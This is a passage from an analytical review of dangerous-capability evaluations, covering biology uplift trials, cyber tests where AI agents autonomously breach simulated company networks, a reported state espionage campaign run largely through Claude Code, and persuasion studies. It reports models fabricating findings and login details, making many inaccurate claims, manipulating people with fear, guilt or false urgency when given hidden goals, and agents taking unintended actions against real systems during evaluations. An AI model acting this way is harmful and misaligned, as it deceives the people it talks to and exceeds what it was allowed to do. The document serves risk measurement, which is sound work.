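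Tacit knowledge could still explain many of the failures. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable approach to cloning failed, and more than four-fifths of the AI group never produced the virus. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. This is limited evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, but it doesn't support the idea that more advice was all they needed. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

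One problem with the claim that the models were merely too weak is that its supporters could make it after any disappointing trial. These were the leading models of their day, and people had already cited their scores as evidence of danger. The recount does support the claim for cloning, because it identifies particular mistakes that newer models no longer make. No comparable evidence yet shows that better advice would have helped the people who failed in the laboratory to succeed.

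Sceptics are therefore right that the mid-2025 models left most beginners far from success, but the trial gives them less reason to expect this to last. If bad advice caused much of the failure, the protection it gave was temporary, because the next release can correct a wrong answer about which DNA to use, and every user benefits at once. Manual skill improves slowly and differs from person to person.

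### What would settle the question for novices

A convincing trial would repeat the comparison with current models and record separately whether each plan could have worked and whether the person carried it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing the work into stages that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers would then see how people perform at each stage, instead of losing most of them at the first hard one.

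It would also help to add a third group that has no AI but receives a correct plan written by an expert. If its members did no better than people with only the internet, the barrier would be manual skill, and better written advice from a model would not remove it. If they did much better, their results would indicate how far beginners might get once models stop making mistakes. A model might take beginners even further because, unlike a written plan, it can answer questions when something goes wrong.

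If 30% of people with current models completed the three core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet, it would be hard to maintain that a lack of practical skill keeps beginners from doing this work, at least in an equipped laboratory. If a large trial instead found 8% against 7%, and the notebooks showed that nearly everyone in the AI group had followed a workable plan, sceptics would have evidence of a practical barrier, which the 2025 trial could not provide. A result in between, such as 12% against 7%, would be harder to interpret. Reliably detecting even a doubling would require more than 300 people in each group.

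Such a trial would still not show whether a beginner could build a weapon. In the 2025 trial, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. The virus was harmless and, according to Active Site, simpler to make than influenza. These features made the work easier than an attacker's would be, but participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

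### What would remain unknown about experts

Results for novices cannot settle how much AI helps people with training. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, experts served only as a comparison and did not use AI. Everyone in the two laboratory studies was a beginner. Anthropic did test trained biologists, but on the protocols they wrote rather than on their results in the laboratory.

The existing evidence leaves open how much models help trained biologists. Trained people can correct the near misses that *BenchBench-Cloning* found, so a plan that is almost right may save them days of work. But a trained biologist might have chosen the right materials without help, in which case the model adds little to a routine task. The gains may be larger in work that is new to the expert, but the novice trials provide no evidence about this.

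A trial of experts would also need different tasks. If nearly everyone in the comparison group can complete a task, the trial cannot detect an increase in success. Researchers would have to measure speed and quality, or choose tasks that are difficult even for specialists. Active Site thinks it could extend its method to participants such as doctoral students. That would be a sensible start, though Righetti's concerns about scarce participants and dangerous results would grow as the tasks got harder.

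## Whether cyber risk should be measured by assisted people or by AI agents working alone

Evaluators can measure cyber risk by testing how much better people attack with AI's help, or how far an AI agent gets with hardly any help from people. The second method is possible because a network intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an agent can attempt all of it. Laboratory biology still needs someone to handle the cells, which makes a trial with human participants the natural test of what AI adds there. In 2026 the two methods gave very different impressions of cyber risk. A trial with 157 people found little clear benefit from AI, while agents working alone finished attacks on simulated company networks that no model had finished before.

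### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI, and the control groups could not. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases including cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack.

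The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They came out between February and August 2025, so the newest were nine months old when RAND published the results in May 2026.

Most differences in how many people completed a chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

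An 18-point gain would matter if real, but chance alone could move the estimate by about 22 points in either direction if each comparison had about 40 people on each side and about half of them finished. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, with a margin of about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore present the gap as limited evidence that AI helps novices more.

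Too few attempts at the harder chains succeeded to show whether AI had helped, but the failures still limit how high the success rate could plausibly be. If none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true success rate would probably be below 4%. This gives some reassurance about what similar people could do in eight hours with 2025 chatbots.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In the four-factor formula that Murray and colleagues use, this kind of help would mainly raise the number of attackers, not the chance that an attempt succeeds. Beginners who start an attack and then fail may do little damage, but they would be ready to benefit from a model that could help with the later steps.

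Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make the benefit look smaller.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas the filters were off in Active Site's biology trial. Leaving safeguards on is right for testing what the public can get from a commercial chatbot, but it may understate what an attacker could get from an unrestricted model.

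Other evidence on who gains most is mixed. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a different pattern from a three-day hacking competition. Experienced teams gained substantially from AI agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The data came from Hack The Box, the company behind the study. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the 120 that used it may have differed in other ways from the 958 that did not.

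Both patterns could be real, since help matters most to people who are already close to succeeding. Those people may be novices if the attack chain is easy, because technical participants can often finish it unaided, and are more likely to be experts if it is hard.

### Agents on a simulated company network

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers planted weaknesses that form a route through the network. The agent starts with access to the network and must copy sensitive data from a protected database.

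The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as falling into nine milestones. AISI counts the steps an agent completes and averages the count over several runs. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in each run. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps are not equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done half the work.

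In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview's attempts varied widely around the average. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The advance over Opus 4.6 therefore looks modest when measured by steps in the unfinished runs, but much larger when measured by finished attacks. Finished attacks are the better guide to serious harm, although a partial intrusion can also do damage.

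AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still outscore the older one by at least the observed margin almost a fifth of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

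AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so an agent has to find its own way to take control of the research systems.

| Model | Simulated network | Runs that reached the goal |
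|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the two Astra models. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed above its "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

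### How fast agents are improving

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a separate set of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and estimated how long experts would need for the rest. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in expert time, that the model could complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

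If the time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was 8 months, which would make the horizon grow nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

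The estimate before those two models does not depend much on any single system, since leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. The test is close to saturation, so AISI can no longer use it to determine how long a task must be before the best models start to fail.

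Progress in open-weight models matters separately because attackers can run them without a company's monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and about as well on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

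If open-weight models continued to lag by four to seven months, they would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. Cost is unlikely to stop many attackers. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

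### RAND's challenges without the participants

The RAND trial and AISI's simulated networks used different tasks, which might explain why their results differed so much. RAND then gave an agent the same challenges its participants had attempted. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process stalled.

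Differences between the tasks therefore cannot explain the contrast. However, RAND had changed both the models and the way people used them.

| | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| People using a chatbot | Nearly everyone failed the harder chains | No result from RAND |
| An agent with little human help | No result from RAND | Solved every challenge |

Results for the two missing combinations would show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting models work alone. If 2025 agents had also solved the challenges, the trial would have understated the danger even while it was running. If people with 2026 chatbots still failed, advice from a chatbot would remain much less effective than having an agent do the work.

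Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but no novices took part in the retest. The researchers already knew the challenges, and a beginner might not recognise a stalled process or know what to do about it. One model also used progress that another model had made on the same target, so at least one run was easier than a fresh start.

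### Why both methods can be right

A trial measures how much a particular group of people gains from AI, while an agent test measures what the system can do when its user contributes very little skill. With a chatbot, a novice has to understand the advice, carry it out and describe what went wrong, and may fail at any of these steps. An agent can do much of that work itself.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *a*, and a share *h* of novices can get hold of the agent, set it up and direct it properly. If novices who cannot do so always fail, the share who succeed is

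*p*₁ = *h* × *a*

In a hypothetical example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time and 30% of novices can use it, 27% of novices would succeed with it. If only 1% could succeed without AI, the uplift would be 26 percentage points. A test of the agent alone would give a success rate of 90%, while a trial of an older chatbot might give 2%, and all of these figures could be correct.

The share *h* is now the most important unknown for novices, and neither method has measured it. It could rise quickly as agents become easier to install, even if the models stop improving. RAND notes that chatbots can already help people install an agent.

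The results of an agent working alone are not an upper limit on what a skilled attacker could do with it either. AISI says that a person steering the agent could improve its results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would address this problem. RAND has tested all three on the same challenges, but its AI-only result comes from a later generation of models.

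### Networks with nobody watching

The Last Ones has no active defenders and no defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Most of the tests described so far also lack active defenders. In a real company, a security team may notice an intruder, cut off its access and fix the weakness it used.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If defenders have a probability *d* of detecting and stopping the attack at each of *n* steps, and an agent would succeed with probability *a* on an undefended network, then its chance of success is

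*a* × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time over 32 steps, a 1% chance of being stopped at each step lowers the overall rate to about 43%. A 5% chance lowers it to about 12%, and a 10% chance to about 2%. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. An agent might take more care if alarms had consequences. It might also finish before anyone responded, for example if the attack took an hour and the security team took a day to investigate an alert.

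Some evidence suggests that agents are improving faster at some parts of an attack than at others. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. But GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

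Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones in one respect, because its machines run automated protection, but nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates issued since September 2026. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

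Other features may have made the attack harder than a real one. The network had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, thinks the network may be more secure than those of many companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

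The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This makes sense for the models' underlying ability, because larger budgets or better tools might improve their results. But their success rate against real companies could be lower than in the tests, because of defenders and a less favourable starting position.

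Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people actively defending the network. Such tests would cost much more and be harder to compare, because the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill. Evaluators would also need to decide whether the defenders may use AI. If both sides gain from it, a test that gives AI only to the attacker will exaggerate the change in risk.

### What attackers have done with agents

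In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation.

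Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies confirm the attacks or look for signs of them on their own networks. Critics also questioned whether the agent had done much that existing automated tools could not, and pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. Anthropic reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

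The 80 to 90% figure is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a few human decisions may require most of the expertise. It is more informative about scale. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits them. A capable state group might have broken into some of these organisations without AI, but perhaps not into as many at once.

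Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, the month RAND's trial began. If Anthropic's account is right, skilled attackers were already getting agents to do most of an operation while novices with chatbots could rarely finish RAND's harder challenges. A trial of novices could not have shown this, and a test of agents working alone would not have measured how much the attackers' own skill contributed.

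The attacks that the NCSC has reported since September 2026 seem to require less expertise. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, criminals and other attackers have broken into systems and disrupted services using autonomous tools designed for organisations to test their own security. Some of these tools are free to download. They find simple weaknesses that organisations have left in place for years rather than new ones.

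Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that attackers combine these tools with cheap open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. The NCSC sees the change in how quickly, persistently and cheaply they can attack. This is closer to what Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said would increase their concern, although they meant free tools for the later stages of a ransomware attack.

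The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department have also recently suffered separate AI-assisted attacks. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written email to an agent that carries out most of an intrusion, so we can learn little about uplift from these cases without an account of what the AI did. In 2026, agents under evaluation at several organisations also took unintended actions against real people or systems, which is further evidence that their abilities are not confined to simulations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this happened in AISI's own tests.

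### Which measure fits which attacker

The test should match the threat model. RAND's trial was a reasonable test of what a beginner could do with a 2025 chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a beginner could do by handing the whole job to a 2026 agent.

| Attacker | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Beginner using a commercial chatbot | Trial with and without the chatbot, with its safeguards on |
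| Beginner using an open-weight agent | The agent's success rate alone, and a trial of whether beginners can set it up and direct it |
| Criminal group seeking more victims | Attacks completed per worker and per dollar, with and without agents |
| State group attacking a protected organisation | Experts with and without agents, against active defenders |

Trials with people lag behind model releases, so agent tests can provide an early warning, particularly when the agent needs almost no input from the user to succeed. A failed agent run is weaker evidence of safety, because a skilled person might have corrected the mistake that stopped it. The quickest way to improve the evidence on beginners would be to repeat RAND's trial with current agents instead of chatbots, and record how many participants get the agent working at all.

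Neither kind of test can show that real attacks have changed. The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 provide one baseline. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* states that the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

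If nationally significant incidents occurred independently and at a constant rate, the next year's total would have to reach about 107 before the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the rise might come from better reporting, a new conflict or a single flaw in widely used software. The total could also stay flat while AI made attacks more common, if defenders improved at the same time.

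Investigators would learn more from the details of individual attacks. They could use records from seized computers or AI companies' logs to find out how many targets each person was handling and which decisions the agent made. More intrusions by people with no previous technical ability would support the claim that agents help novices. If known groups began attacking many more organisations without hiring more people, that would suggest that existing attackers had become more productive. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects this second kind of change. It expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals.

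## How persuasive current systems are, and why

Persuasion is easier to test than biology or hacking because the model itself does the persuading and the participants are the kind of people it might try to influence, so nobody has to stand in for an attacker. A session takes minutes and needs no laboratory, so researchers can recruit thousands or tens of thousands of people, while the main laboratory and hacking trials had about 150 participants each. The larger samples make the estimates much more precise, although it is less clear what those estimates mean outside the experiment.

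### The standard experiment

A participant reads a statement about a policy and rates how far they agree with it, from 0 to 100. They then chat by text with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group also rates the statement before and after a chat, but their chat is about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers assign people to the groups at random.

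Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40. After the conversations, the persuasion group averages 53 and the control group 42. The effect is then

(53 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 11 points

The two-point change in the control group has causes other than persuasion. People answer a little differently the second time, and those who gave an extreme first answer tend to give a milder second one. Researchers usually compare the final ratings and adjust statistically for the initial ones, which gives nearly the same result as comparing the changes when the groups start with similar average ratings.

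An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest didn't move.

The result also depends on what the control group does. The same chatbot would look more persuasive if the control group chatted about pets than if it read one-sided material, as the control group did in Google DeepMind's manipulation study.

### Size, training and instructions

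*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what makes a model persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, less than many people had expected. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to get the same gain from size.

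The two versions differed in their post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a finished model responds. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried their own post-training method. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A person or group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's model or its safeguards. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to the leading commercial models.

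Models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. They moved people's views by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average, even when the model was given a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion.

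The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

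In the most persuasive conditions, models shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model runs short of true ones that support its side.

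### Against practised human persuaders

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how large a shift a person could produce in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

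The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Another group was selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and another was made up of professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

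| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. No individual human persuader was reliably better than AI.

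Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's lead had started at 6.0 points in the analysis that compares the debaters before and after coaching, so it narrowed more than the table suggests.

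A final experiment tested whether the advantage extends to donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain. Both Claude and the canvassers communicated by typing, and canvassers may do better when a donor can see or hear them.

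### Why the quantity of information matters

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether this explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending it.

When the models were slowed and their messages were shorter, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed models had the same knowledge and instructions, and people talked to them for about as many turns. If AI's advantage came from choosing better arguments or phrasing them better, some of it should have remained in the shorter messages.

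The restriction changed both length and speed, so its effect alone cannot show that information was what mattered, but other results suggest that it was. Under the restriction, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than the number of words did.

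Extra claims probably help less as they accumulate. The 2025 experiments suggested that each extra claim adds about 0.3 points, so 25 more claims should have added 7.5 points, but the difference between the restricted and unrestricted models was 4.2 points. If claims explain that whole difference, and each doubling of their number adds about the same amount, then each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

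The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The figures for the coached debaters imply that they made only four or five checkable claims per conversation. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive, so each claim from a debater seems to have persuaded people more than each claim from a model. AI may outperform experts because it makes enough claims to make up for each one being less persuasive.

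It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a long list could then persuade people who hadn't evaluated any of the claims. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

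Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that the relevance of a model's arguments can matter more than their volume. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 2,193 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a model then argued against it. The researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which ones the persuasive effect depended on. The effect weakened substantially when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, but not when they halved the length of its replies or replaced the whole conversation with a single message written for that person.

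A difference in the single messages may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that conversation is far more persuasive than a single message. The single messages in the 2025 experiments were general, while Costello and colleagues had already asked people for their reasons, so the model could address them directly. On a broad policy question, the model may lack information about which consideration matters to someone, and making many claims is one way to address it. This explanation would fit both sets of results, although nobody has tested it directly.

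### Changing a belief and prompting an action

Information does not seem to explain why people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to ask British adults to sign real petitions. Signing required giving a name and an email address on a separate website. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

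They also tried eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best approach let the model combine all the strategies and raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. The effect on signatures is closer to a campaign getting its own supporters to turn out.

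Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it gained. The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants, because the correlation was calculated across 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Still, an evaluator who measures only opinions could easily misidentify the most dangerous model or strategy.

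### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with political video advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, because many voters see such advertisements and most never meet a champion debater. Its two experiments, run in 2025, covered seven models and 19,145 people. The results are percentages of people who took the desired side after the conversation, so they are not comparable with points on the 0 to 100 scale.

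On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the video by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least, with GPT and Gemini in between.

The immigration comparison is more reliable than the minimum-wage one, because a technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank. Chen and colleagues instead estimated that video's effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the participants. Without the adjustment, the video's effect would be 9.7 points and the chatbots' lead would shrink from nearly 8 points to 4. Both comparisons also compare a conversation of about seven turns with a minute or less of video. They show that one conversation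 persuades more than one viewing of an advertisement, but a campaign can show a voter the same advertisement many times.

Chen and colleagues also used the fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 experiments, but it gave no overall advantage. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When they had a model rate the conversations, prominent sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views changed. Urging people to do something, such as call a representative, had the strongest association.

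This is the best evidence against the view that supplying information is a generally reliable way to persuade. It does not refute the experiment with the slowed models, because telling a model to use facts is not the same as having it make more claims, and Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was without counting claims. The association with calls to action may also reflect reverse causation, since a model may be more likely to suggest a next step once someone has begun to agree. For now, the quantity of information explains fairly well why AI is more persuasive than human experts on British policy questions, but it predicts poorly which instruction will make a given model most persuasive.

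### Manipulative techniques and their effects

None of these results shows whether a model persuaded people fairly. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and scored the model's tendency to manipulate separately from how effectively it did so.

Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour one investment, and one of two sets of instructions for pursuing it. One set told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, while the other named none and told it not to deceive. A second model then checked the replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

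In the public policy conversations, the model used at least one of these manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. The two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or offered a donation.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to fear because someone is resisting, which would make the technique look less effective than it is.

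Efficacy also varied with the subject.

| Subject | What participants decided | Result compared with one-sided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a proposal | Both versions changed more beliefs and gained more petition signatures, but not more donations |
| Finance | How to divide a sum between two invented funds | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus |
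| Health | Which of two invented supplements to prefer | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences, and the other version strengthened fewer; neither changed behaviour |

The version told to manipulate did better on one measure of belief in finance and one in health. The researchers counted manipulation techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether more frequent manipulation was the reason. The weak result in health may reflect the model's safety training or the comparison, because the reading material there was written as reviews from other users and was unusually convincing.

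Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on policy and health, for example, even though fewer of them became more confident in their existing beliefs. A test on British or American volunteers may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect elsewhere.

A model's propensity to manipulate does not reliably predict how effective its manipulation is, so a company that sets a threshold for manipulation has to specify which of the two it will measure.

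### What paid participants can show

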